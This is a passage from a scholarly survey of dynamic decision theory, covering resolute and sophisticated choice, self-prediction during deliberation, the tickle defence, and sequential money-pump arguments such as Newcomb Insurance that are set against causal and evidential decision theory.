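Jackson and Pargetter can answer part of this objection. They agree that the professor ought to accept and write the review, but deny that this implies he ought to accept. They judge the first claim by comparing whole courses of action, and the second by comparing accepting with declining, given what he would do next. So he is still open to criticism if he declines, because he fails to take the best course. The drawback is that he can't do everything he ought to do, because he can't both decline and take a course that begins with accepting.

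Actualism seems to give better advice about how to answer the editor, because if a possibilist persuades the professor to accept, the editor won't get a review. The possibilist's argument is stronger as a criticism of the professor. Hedden claims that treating options as decisions resolves conflicts like this, where an agent's doubts about her self-control seem to support incompatible claims about what she ought to do. If the professor believes he wouldn't stick to a decision to accept and write the review, that decision has little value for him, and he should decide to decline.

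Actualism judges the present act by its actual payoff, given what the agent would in fact do later. A sophisticated agent does the same but has to rely on a forecast of those later acts. The two sides agree if the professor is resolute, because he would write the review if he accepted.

### Two readings of resoluteness

A resolute agent might differ from the professor in either of two ways. On one reading, she can commit herself internally, so that making up her mind ensures she will later carry out the plan even if she would then prefer not to. This resembles Strotz's precommitment, but without outside help. Sophisticated agents have no reason to object to such a power, since an agent who knows she has it can include it in her forecast of her later acts.

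On the other reading, a resolute agent is sensitive to her past plans. When she reaches the second choice point, having planned to stop affects how she evaluates stopping. This reading conflicts with separability, the principle that an agent at a later choice point should choose as she would if the tree began there. Sophisticated agents accept separability, so they treat earlier plans as irrelevant when they reach a later choice point.

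Lotito's accounts of McClennen contain both ideas. In one passage, the resolute agent deliberately makes a choice that he disprefers, which suggests commitment. In another, he treats a choice within a sequence differently from the same choice on its own, which suggests sensitivity. An agent can have either without the other. A person with great willpower might force herself through a plan that she no longer sees any reason to follow, while a weaker person might regard her plan as an excellent reason to stop but continue anyway.

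The two readings also lead to different judgments about rationality. If the potential addict stops through commitment alone, he acts against his desires at that moment. Stopping is then irrational by the definition used here, although it completes the plan that is best by his earlier desires. If he stops because his plan has affected what he now wants, stopping may be rational. But he is then no longer quite like Hammond's addict, who simply prefers to continue once he has tried the drug. (Whether a past plan gives an agent a reason to act is a matter for a later section.)

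McClennen thought there were limits on when agents could be resolute. According to Lotito, he thought a person could plausibly manage it if both her earlier and her later self would do better as a result. We can't tell from Hammond's example whether the potential addict meets this condition, because it depends on how he would rank having abstained, the sophisticated choice, once he had tried the drug. If he would rank it below trying the drug and then stopping, both selves do better through resolution; if above, only the earlier self does. Even in the first case, the later self would do better still by continuing to take the drug, so he has a reason to welcome the plan to stop but not clearly a reason to carry it out.

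### Between sophistication and resolution

McClennen was mainly interested in agents whose tastes stay the same but whose preferences between gambles violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent's preference between two gambles should not change if we mix each with a third gamble in the same proportion.

Imagine a wheel that gives an agent an 89% chance of a fixed prize. If she doesn't win that prize, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of $5 million and one chance in eleven of nothing. When the fixed prize is $1 million, many people would plan to take the certain million. When the fixed prize is nothing, many of the same people would plan to gamble. This is a version of a paradox due to the economist Maurice Allais, and no assignment of utilities fits both plans. The first requires the following:

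0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U($0)

The second requires the opposite inequality.

Once the wheel has stopped without giving her the fixed prize, she has the same choice in both versions. If she considers that choice by itself, she will choose the same way in both and so abandon one of her plans. A sophisticated agent foresees this and rejects that plan from the start, while a resolute agent carries out both plans.

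In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz proposes wise choice, a policy between sophisticated and resolute choice. A wise agent uses backward induction, as a sophisticated agent does, but gives up separability. Rabinowicz (2020) explains in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* that she predicts her later choices from what she now prefers on the supposition that she is in the later situation. That situation can include what she did earlier, what she might have done and what she planned. For example, she may now prefer the gamble on the supposition that she has already faced and avoided an 89% chance of getting nothing. She can then predict that she will gamble and plan on it, even if she would take the certain million in a choice with no such history.

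A resolute agent assumes that a series of choices has the same solution as a single choice among whole plans. Rabinowicz rejects this assumption too. His wise agent adopts a plan only if it looks best as a whole and she expects to prefer each step when she comes to it. Rabinowicz considers whether this is just sophisticated choice with a fuller description of the problem. For example, we could treat "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a different outcome from "nothing". He thinks this redescription is possible but has drawbacks and limits.

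Wise choice suits agents whose present preferences about a later situation match the ones they will have when they reach it. The potential addict's preferences do not match, because he now prefers that, if he tries the drug, he then stop, but once he has tried it he will prefer to continue. If he forecast his later choice from his present preference, he would try the drug and end with 0, like the naive agent.

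## Can a person predict her own choice while she is making it?

A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices as she would predict another person's. It is less clear whether she can predict the choice she is making now. Several earlier calculations assumed she can. The traveller in Death in Damascus was 80% confident he would flee, and Casey gave himself one chance in a million of taking envelope *d*. EDT seems to need such probabilities too, because its formula for P(S | A) divides by P(A), the agent's probability of doing A.

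Predictions and decisions rest on different grounds. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your behavior, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. Their announcement is good evidence that you will walk, but it isn't a reason to walk. Someone who decides to take a walk also has a view about what she will do at lunchtime, but her view rests on her reasons for walking. The dispute is over whether she can hold both kinds of view about the same act at once.

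### The betting argument

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think an agent can't usefully predict her own choice while she is making it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi defends two theses. The weak thesis is that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility while she deliberates. The strong thesis is that she should not assign any probability to taking a particular option, although she can be certain that she will take one of them.

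Levi's argument for the strong thesis relies on the link between probabilities and bets. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose a woman can have tea, which is worth $10 to her, or coffee, which is worth $8. Before she picks, we offer her a ticket that pays $1 if she picks tea.

1. She now has four options. If the ticket costs 90 cents, tea with the ticket is worth $10.10, tea alone $10, coffee alone $8 and coffee with the ticket $7.10.
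2. Tea with the ticket is best at any price below $1, so her fair price for the ticket is the full $1.
3. If her fair price measures her probability, she is certain that she will pick tea.
4. By the weak thesis, coffee is then not one of her options.

The same reasoning applies whenever she prefers some options to others. Her only options would be the ones it is rational to choose, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi therefore rejects assigning a probability to her own choice as useless, because she can't use it to work out what her options are worth. He doesn't claim that assigning one is incoherent.

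Bets on coffee have a related problem, which Rabinowicz (2002) summarizes in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* Her willingness to bet on an option depends on her net gain and on how much she values the option, not on the odds. Coffee plus a $2 profit is worth as much to her as tea, so she would pay up to $3 for a ticket that pays $5 if she picks coffee, and up to $8 for one that pays $10. These prices correspond to probabilities of 60% and 80%, but neither measures how likely she was to pick coffee before we offered the ticket.

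Rabinowicz replies that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such probabilities. The offer changes what she is likely to do, but she may still have had a probability before we made it. Levi quotes another of Rabinowicz's objections, this one to the second step. If she has any doubt that she will pick tea after buying the ticket, she shouldn't pay $1 for it, since she could lose the dollar and could not make a profit. Levi answers that, by stipulation, she can choose to buy the ticket and pick tea as a package, which leaves no room for doubt. He thinks that if she is unsure whether she will pick tea, the choice is not yet under her control and she isn't deliberating about it.

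Levi's answer protects the argument only for agents who are sure they will carry out their choices, and it does not answer Rabinowicz's first reply. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the disagreement is about words. If a probability is whatever an agent's bets reveal, she has none for her present act. She does have one if her phone keeps a running estimate of what she will do and we count its estimates as hers whenever she has none of her own. Liu and Price point out that the philosopher James Joyce, who opposes Levi, agrees with him on the more important point that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. For example, a woman who has picked tea every day for a year can set that record aside when she asks which drink she would prefer.

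Alan Hajek rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's position in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and suggests several uses for the probabilities a person assigns to her own choice while making it. Katia Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that he overlooks the most plausible version of Levi's position.

Levi thinks his thesis removes the conflict over Newcomb's problem. The usual description gives how often the predictor's forecasts come true. To work out how likely the opaque box is to be full if the agent takes only that box, we also need to know how often he makes each forecast, and the two figures together determine how many people take one box. In the earlier example, 199 of the 10,100 people did, so an agent who applied the figures to herself would give herself a 2% probability of taking one box. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem. However,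 a one-boxer can start from the probability of a full box given each act, without deriving it from the frequency of forecasts. She then needs no probability for her own act, so the conflict returns.

### Deliberation as a process

The philosopher Brian Skyrms instead lets an agent assign probabilities to her present options and studies how those probabilities change as she thinks. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes the model. The agent calculates what each act is worth and becomes more confident that she will choose the one that now looks better. That change is evidence about what a predictor foresaw, so she recalculates. When her probabilities stop changing, she has reached a deliberational equilibrium.

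In a variant of Death in Damascus, fleeing to Aleppo reduces the traveller's payoff by 16. As before, survival is worth 100, death is worth 0 and the forecast is 90% accurate. If x is his probability of fleeing, his probability that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8x. The CDT values are then as follows.

Fleeing: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 16 = 74 − 80x

Staying: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

Suppose he starts out 80% confident that he will flee and, at each step, changes x by 1/400 of the difference between the two values.

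| Step | Probability of fleeing | Value of fleeing | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 10.0 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 22.8 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 30.5 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 35.1 | 48.9 |

Each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to x = 0.4, where both acts are worth 42. He would approach the same point from below if he started at 10%. But he needs to adjust gradually, because if he changed x by 1/80 of the difference, he would jump from 80% to 0 and back forever.

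Joyce thinks a fully rational decision uses all the available information, including what the agent learns from her own inclinations. On this view, the traveller should not act while he is still 80% confident of fleeing. At the equilibrium, CDT permits either act, but he still has to pick one, and once he does, the other will look better. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) objects more generally that the values an agent calculates just before deciding are out of date once she decides, because her decision is new evidence.

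William Harper's solution lets the agent randomize. In the original Death in Damascus, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable, although neither fleeing nor staying is. Weirich objects that randomizing may be impossible or carry a heavy penalty, and that the agent would still have a rational choice in such cases.

The outcome of deliberation can also depend on where it starts. Amelia's godfather put $1 in envelope *a* or $2 in *b*, whichever he predicted she would take. By CDT, *a* has the higher expected value only if her probability of taking it is above two thirds. Under Skyrms's process, she therefore becomes certain of taking *a* if she starts above that figure, and *b* if she starts below it. Weirich discusses a problem with the same payoffs and holds that *b* is the rational choice, since someone who takes *b* ends up with more. Yet Skyrms's process can lead Amelia to *a* merely because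 she began with a hunch that she would choose it.

### The tickle defence

In Newcomb's problem, the process doesn't change what CDT recommends, because taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. It might change what EDT recommends.

Suppose the predictor bases his forecasts on an inclination that people can feel. Among those who feel inclined to take both boxes, the opaque box is full 1% of the time, whatever they choose. An agent who notices this inclination in herself no longer learns anything about the box from her act, so EDT values the acts as follows:

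One box: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If she instead feels inclined to take one box, and the box is full 99% of the time for such people, the expected values are $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both. Either way, EDT now agrees with CDT that she should take both. Philosophers call such a feeling a tickle. The tickle defence is the argument that EDT agrees with CDT because of it.

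Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a signal of this kind. Whatever enabled the predictor to forecast her act must affect the act through her beliefs and desires, because these are what a rational agent acts on. If she knows what they are, she can't learn anything more about the box from her act. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, made a similar argument about the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. Defenders of EDT used the same idea when they replied that Joe's wish to be an academic was already evidence about his genes.

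David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise agents who misjudge the strength of their desires or whose choices have other causes. Huttegger replies that CDT idealizes too, since it requires agents to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory.

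Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, raises a different objection. A woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that she is very unlikely to go to the lobby unless the signal influences her. Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −1 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. If she thinks it 2% likely that there is popcorn, going has a CDT value of −9.6 and staying is clearly better. But if she thinks popcorn is 99% likely given that she goes, going has an EDT value of 9.8.

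Self-knowledge doesn't help her, because as she becomes more confident that she will go, she also becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Even if her act eventually provides no further evidence, by then she will be nearly certain that she will go and that there is popcorn, and she will still go. A follower of CDT with the same initial beliefs stays in her seat. The tickle defence is more likely to work in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes dominates, whereas neither going nor staying does.

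For a time, Jeffrey required that an act still have the highest EDT value supposing the agent has finally decided on it. He gave up this rule because Bas van Fraassen suggested a prisoner's dilemma in which anything that prevented one prisoner from carrying out her decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Her act therefore remains evidence about the other prisoner's act even when she knows what she has decided.

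### Does self-knowledge lead to two boxes?

Skyrms found a problem for the tickle defence even in Newcomb's problem. Let the gap be the amount by which a full box is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In EDT, the value of taking both boxes minus the value of taking one is:

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × gap

Taking both looks better only when the gap is below 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap is large when the agent is undecided and closes as she becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent therefore leans toward one box. As she grows more confident of taking one box, the gap shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 the acts are equally good and she stops adjusting. Any more confidence would make taking both look better, and she would drift back. She therefore remains almost certain that she will take one box, and she reaches two-boxing only if she starts out nearly certain of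 it. EDT arguably permits either act at this equilibrium, but CDT forbids one-boxing.

Huttegger agrees that the agent's confidence shifts toward the act that looks better, but he changes the assumption about the gap between the two probabilities of a full box. In his model, the gap closes because she keeps learning about her own beliefs and desires, whatever she currently expects to do. Once the two probabilities are equal, they stay equal.

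Suppose the gap starts at 0.98 and each round of reflection halves it. After nine rounds it is 0.0019 and she is still moving toward one box, but after the tenth it is just under 0.001 and she starts moving back toward two. If she can keep thinking long enough, she becomes certain that she will take both. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point, and that the details of the adjustment rule matter little.

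He changes the assumption because, at Skyrms's equilibrium, the agent's act is still evidence about the box, so she has more to learn. A tie between the acts gives her no reason to stop thinking. This argument is convincing for an agent who loses nothing by thinking longer, but an agent who has to act after five rounds will take one box.

Huttegger limits his conclusion to agents who act with "integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. An agent may reasonably believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover herself. Her act can then remain evidence of the prediction however long she reflects, and if the remaining gap is large enough, EDT still favors taking one box.

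This is a large exception. The agent may believe that the predictor is 99% accurate even about people who share all her feelings and self-knowledge. Newcomb's problem allows this, and many one-boxers have such a predictor in mind. Huttegger thinks the agent's position is uncomfortable under either theory. If she follows CDT, she takes both boxes while believing that something besides her reasons helped to determine her choice, so she may, as he puts it, "choose correctly for the wrong reasons."

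### Spohn's causal argument for one box

Spohn also starts from an agent's knowledge of herself, but he concludes that she should take one box. A strategy usually specifies how to respond to outside events, such as an opponent's move in chess. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn makes strategies depend instead on the agent's future decision situations, which consist of the beliefs and desires she will have when she chooses. Learning something puts her in a superior situation and forgetting puts her in an inferior one, while some changes of taste lead to situations she can't rank. She should seek superior situations and guard against inferior ones. Hammond's potential addict only predicts what he will later want, but Spohn would also have him ask whether he will want it in a superior or inferior situation.

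Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, applies the same idea to the choice an agent is making now. He had defended two-boxing since 1976. His new theory uses a reflexive model, which includes the agent's decision, together with the beliefs and desires behind it, as a cause of her act. The decision can also have other effects, since people's intentions often show in their faces and gestures. Eells had already drawn a model of this kind for Newcomb's problem, and Spohn makes one change to it.

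```
Eells:  earlier cause --+--> prediction
                        |
                        +--> decision --> act

Spohn:  decision --+--> prediction
                   |
                   +--> act
```

In Eells's model, the agent's decision has no influence on the prediction, so she should take both boxes. In Spohn's model, her decision causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box therefore leads to a much higher average payoff, and a causal decision theorist should decide to do so.

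Spohn removes the decision from the model and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow means that the decision caused both the act and the prediction, not that the act changes the past. The smaller model assigns no probabilities to the agent's present options, so Spohn keeps the principle he shares with Levi.

Spohn accepts evidence as a guide to action only in some cases. He would let people smoke if a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke, but not if the desire itself caused cancer. His argument also doesn't change the fact that taking both boxes is the correct act by actual payoff.

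Two-boxers can accept all this about Spohn's diagram but deny that it describes Newcomb's problem. The predictor made his forecast before the agent stood in front of the boxes, perhaps before she had heard of them. If she decides only now, her decision can't have caused the forecast. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He concedes that this reply may be the weak part of his account. His argument is stronger for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone knowingly forms an intention before a machine detects it.

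The arrow from act to prediction is also open to dispute. An arrow between two effects of a common cause would normally run from the earlier to the later, which here means from the prediction to the act. Causal theorists delete arrows that lead into the act an agent is choosing, so this one would disappear and two-boxing would again be best. Spohn reverses it because he thinks the order of the two effects in time shouldn't matter. A two-boxer can answer that, in choosing her act, the agent breaks its link with anything earlier, including an earlier commitment. (*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox* offers another route to one-boxing, in a reply to Spohn that adds non-causal knowledge to a causal model.)

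Spohn's argument requires that the agent's early commitment be the decision that controls her act. The comparison with polar bears shows at most that she is disposed to take one box, and a two-boxer will regard this disposition as the same thing as Eells's earlier cause. If she can reconsider when she sees the boxes, her act depends on a later decision, which comes after the prediction. Spohn therefore defines being decided so that it excludes reconsidering. This works if she is unable to reconsider, but it is then hard to see what she is still choosing. If she is able to, Spohn must explain why she should keep a commitment she never knowingly made when taking both boxes would make her $1,000 richer.

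## Does sophisticated choice still work when a predictor has foreseen the choices?

The potential addict got into difficulty because his desires changed, but a predictor can create a conflict between an agent's earlier and later choices even when her desires stay the same. While a follower of CDT is choosing, she doesn't treat her act as evidence about the prediction. Once she has acted, she does, and she uses that evidence in her next choice. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that this shift exposes followers of CDT to guaranteed losses, and that CDT is therefore wrong.

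### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's best-known example comes from his 2014 book defending EDT, which Weirich (2015) reviews in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening anything, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 if the prediction was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. A bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 if the prediction was wrong and loses $25 if it was right.

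| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. A sophisticated agent works backward, starting with the bet she will make after choosing her boxes. At that point she will be 99% confident that the predictor foresaw her choice. Betting "accurate" will then have an expected value of 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24, and betting "inaccurate" will have an expected value of −$24. She will therefore bet "accurate" whichever boxes she takes.

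Let p be her probability, as of when she chooses the boxes, that he predicted one box. If she follows CDT, p is the same for both acts.

One box: p × $125 − (1 − p) × $75 = $200p − $75

Both boxes: $25

She takes one box if p is above one half and both if it is below.

A naive agent starts on the plan that CDT ranks best of the four, which always includes betting "inaccurate". That bet is worth $75 combined with one box and $200p − $25 combined with both, so she takes both boxes if p is above one half and one box if it is below. The sophisticated agent does the reverse. When the time comes to bet, the naive agent abandons her plan and bets "accurate".

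Both agents make a sequence of choices that is worse than another in every state. Taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "accurate", whatever the prediction was. Taking one box and betting "inaccurate" likewise pays $50 more than taking both and betting "accurate".

The agent can still do well on average. On average, taking one box and betting "accurate" gains $123, whereas the sequence that dominates it loses $23. A follower of EDT would choose the $123 sequence and see nothing wrong with it. The example is awkward for causal decision theorists because they use dominance to defend two-boxing.

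### Does the dominance argument extend to sequences?

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* sets out the principle behind that defence, which is that you should not choose an act if you know that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Jill knows that some drug is better than drug A but can't tell which one, so the principle doesn't rule out drug A. Ahmed holds that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept its counterpart for sequences, which is that you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Followers of CDT violate the principle for sequences in Newcomb Insurance, so Ahmed concludes that they have no good reason to accept the one for single acts.

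Schwarz replies that the two principles have different support. He says we should avoid acts we know to be worse because we should do as well as we can in our present situation. When the agent chooses her boxes, she controls only that choice. She might notice that it would be better to take both and then bet "inaccurate", but she can't make herself bet that way later. Weirich similarly argues that an agent controls her present options directly and a sequence only indirectly. He would judge a sequence by judging each choice in it.

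Schwarz compares the agent at the two stages to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can bring about the better result alone, so neither makes a mistake by confessing.

The comparison with the prisoners is weaker than it looks, because each prisoner wants to shorten her own sentence, while the agent in Newcomb Insurance cares about the same total at both stages. Schwarz himself says in *More troublesome sequential choices* that people who care only about the total good can't face a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

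A better comparison is two colleagues who want to have lunch together. They both prefer the good restaurant, but each goes to the bad one because she expects the other to be there. Neither can do better by changing only her own choice. Newcomb Insurance has this structure once we hold the prediction fixed. If the predictor expected one box, taking one box and choosing "accurate" pays $125, while taking both boxes and choosing "inaccurate" pays $175. In either case, changing only one of the two choices lowers the payoff.

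However, colleagues who choose in turn can solve their problem, because the second can see the first at the good restaurant and follow her. The agent can't do this because her later self doesn't know what the predictor expected. If she takes both boxes, she will treat that as evidence that he foresaw it, and will then bet "accurate". Schwarz is therefore right that she can't bring about the better sequence, but this is because her evidence changes, not because her aims conflict.

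Schwarz accepts a strange consequence of his reply, which is that CDT's advice about the bet depends on when the agent makes it. According to CDT, she should bet "inaccurate" if she chooses her boxes and her bet at the same moment, but "accurate" if she bets a moment later, although all she has learned in between is what she did. Schwarz thinks this difference is justified because she controls both choices only when she makes them together. He also denies that she changes her mind about the bet, because if she knows from the start that she will take one box, she already prefers to bet "accurate".

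I think this is enough to defend the principle for single acts. It doesn't restore dynamic consistency, because the agent would reject the sequence of choices she goes on to make if she evaluated it in advance as a whole plan.

### Paying to avoid an offer

The agent in Newcomb Insurance may still win money. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a follower of CDT loses money by accepting an offer she could refuse. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. His predictions are 75% accurate, and she has no way to randomize that he can't foresee.

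Whichever box she buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so she loses 25 cents on average. A follower of EDT buys nothing. To work out what a follower of CDT does, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box.

Chance of money in the first box: p₀ + p₂

Chance of money in the second box: p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 50% or more. By CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it. The case closely resembles the Frustrater, except that the agent there only misses the chance of $40.

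Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he won't offer them if she pays him 20 cents. She can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. If she is sophisticated, she forecasts that she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

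This is a diachronic Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss. A naive buyer would turn down Monday's offer, buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so the sophisticated buyer saves 5 cents by looking ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. When she uses backward induction on Monday, she is only responding to the choice she expects to make on Tuesday, which may or may not be a mistake.

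### Causalist replies

The seller needs only a slight advantage over guessing, which weakens an objection a causal decision theorist might raise, that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. If the seller were right 60% of the time, he could put $2.40 in the boxes instead of $3. By CDT, one of them would still look worth at least 20 cents more than its price, but the buyer would lose 4 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost against human players. They add that a seller could predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if he had its source code.

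Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller couldn't foresee how it would land. But under CDT, she never strictly prefers the coin to the better-looking box. The seller can also empty both boxes if he sees a coin toss. Randomizing would then cost her about $1, so she would go back to picking a box.

Schwarz rejects the version of CDT that the argument uses, because it lets the buyer act on the probabilities she had before deliberating. He requires an option to still have the highest expected utility when she chooses it. Buying a box fails this requirement, because deciding to buy one makes the other look better, and buying nothing fails it too. Schwarz thinks the buyer should stay undecided between the boxes, which is a deliberational equilibrium if the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end. In that case she has an even chance of $3, makes an average profit of 50 cents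 and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee the outcome, there is no equilibrium, and Schwarz says only that buying nothing seems better than buying a box.

Another change to CDT gives clearer advice. Suppose the buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If she judges each act by the probabilities that are worst for it, she buys nothing. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since taking both is $1,000 better on any probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as a substantial change to CDT, but it would let a two-boxer escape their argument.

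They also consider having the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. She would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing is a better plan than paying. But she might still buy a box, since the seller had already made his prediction by Monday. The proposal also makes irrelevant choices matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she must follow the plan that looked best at her first decision, she must take one box, but only because she had a choice about the peppermint before the predictor examined her.

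A final defence is that agents can reasonably view a choice differently at different times. A follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but would take both boxes afterwards because she can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that no such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already filled the boxes and the buyer learns nothing new about them.

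### Paying to swap boxes

The changes to CDT that depend on instability don't help in a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*. An agent will receive the contents of box A, B or C, and must pay if the amount inside is negative. The predictor is 80% accurate about which box she will end up with, and divides the rest of his predictions equally between the other two.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
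|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

She picks A. An assistant then offers to swap it for B for $60, and C is no longer available. Let a be her probability of keeping A. The CDT values are:

Keep A: $70a − $70

Swap for B: $70a − $60

Swapping is $10 better whatever a is, so even the revised versions of CDT that Gallow discusses require it. If she had picked B, she would have paid to swap it for C, and if she had picked C, she would have paid to swap it for A. She loses $60 on average, although she could have had her final box free by picking it first. A follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even on average.

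Two-boxers blame their loss in Newcomb's problem on having less money available, but Gallow concedes that they can't do so here. He instead calls this loss a tragedy of the commons within one person. Schwarz rejects that comparison when everyone has the same aim. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor tends to leave the bill in the first box of someone who will swap. When the predictor has correctly foreseen that she will end up with B, swapping saves her $40, so the swap is correct by actual payoff. But this doesn't explain away the loss, because she could have taken B for free moments earlier.

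### Paying not to look

Followers of EDT can also pay to avoid their own later choices. Suppose that the agent in the usual version of Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before choosing. If she looks, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor is 99% accurate, he has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. Her expected payoff is then $11,000 if she looks, as for two-boxing in the usual version, and $990,000 if she doesn't, as for one-boxing. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. This figure assumes that her utility equals dollars, that the predictor is equally accurate whether or not she looks, and that paying gives her no further evidence about his forecast. It also assumes that she can't bind herself to take one box after looking, and that she treats her forecast of her own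 later choice as evidence about what she would see. A follower of CDT takes both boxes either way and would pay nothing.

Gallow makes the behaviour look worse by having the agent play on behalf of a poor orphan, Oliver, who has seen inside the boxes. One box always contains $10 more than the other, but a 90% accurate predictor has added $100 to both boxes if he expected her to take the one with less. The game's producers will let Oliver tell her what he saw, but if she refuses to listen, they will take $60 from him. She expects him to get $90 if she stays ignorant and $20 if she listens, so she lets them take the $60.

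Her position in Newcomb's problem resembles that of the buyer on Monday. If she pays to avoid looking and then takes one box, she does worse in every state than if she had looked for free and still taken one box. That sequence is also better on average, so she can't dismiss the comparison as a causal theorist's use of dominance. She avoids it only because she knows that she would take both boxes after looking. (The version in which both boxes are transparent, so that she has no choice about looking, belongs to the next section.)

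Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that EDT is dynamically inconsistent in cases like this, but think its inconsistency is easier to excuse. Seeing the money changes what her choice is evidence for, and no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. This difference is real, but it explains her change of mind better than it justifies spending $979,000 to prevent it.

She may still end up richer than a follower of CDT, who averages $11,000, but this isn't true of every such case. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, discusses Ian Wells's two-step game, in which a follower of EDT pays to restrict her own later choices and predictably does worse than a follower of CDT. Ahmed objects that the two agents don't start in the same position, because each knows which theory she will use later. Weatherson replies that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about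 what they face, so the objection would equally rule out the argument that one-boxers get richer.

### Formulas for sequences of choices

The value of looking depends on whether an agent treats her later acts as evidence, and the single-choice formulas for EDT and CDT don't settle this. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives formulas for an agent who acts, observes something, and acts again. The paper is concerned with artificial agents whose surroundings contain information about them, such as a predictor who has read their source code.

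Let h be the history of her acts and observations so far, a her next act, e what she then observes, and u(e) its utility. The value of a after h is the sum, over every possible e, of:

P(e | …) × [u(e) + value of continuing after h, a and e]

In backward induction, the agent adopts a plan that prescribes the best act after every history, given that she will follow the plan later. The theories differ in what they substitute for the dots.

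| Theory | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|
| EDT by next act | P(e \| h, a) |
| EDT by whole plan | P(e \| h, a, and she follows the plan afterwards) |
| CDT | P(e \| h, do(a)) |

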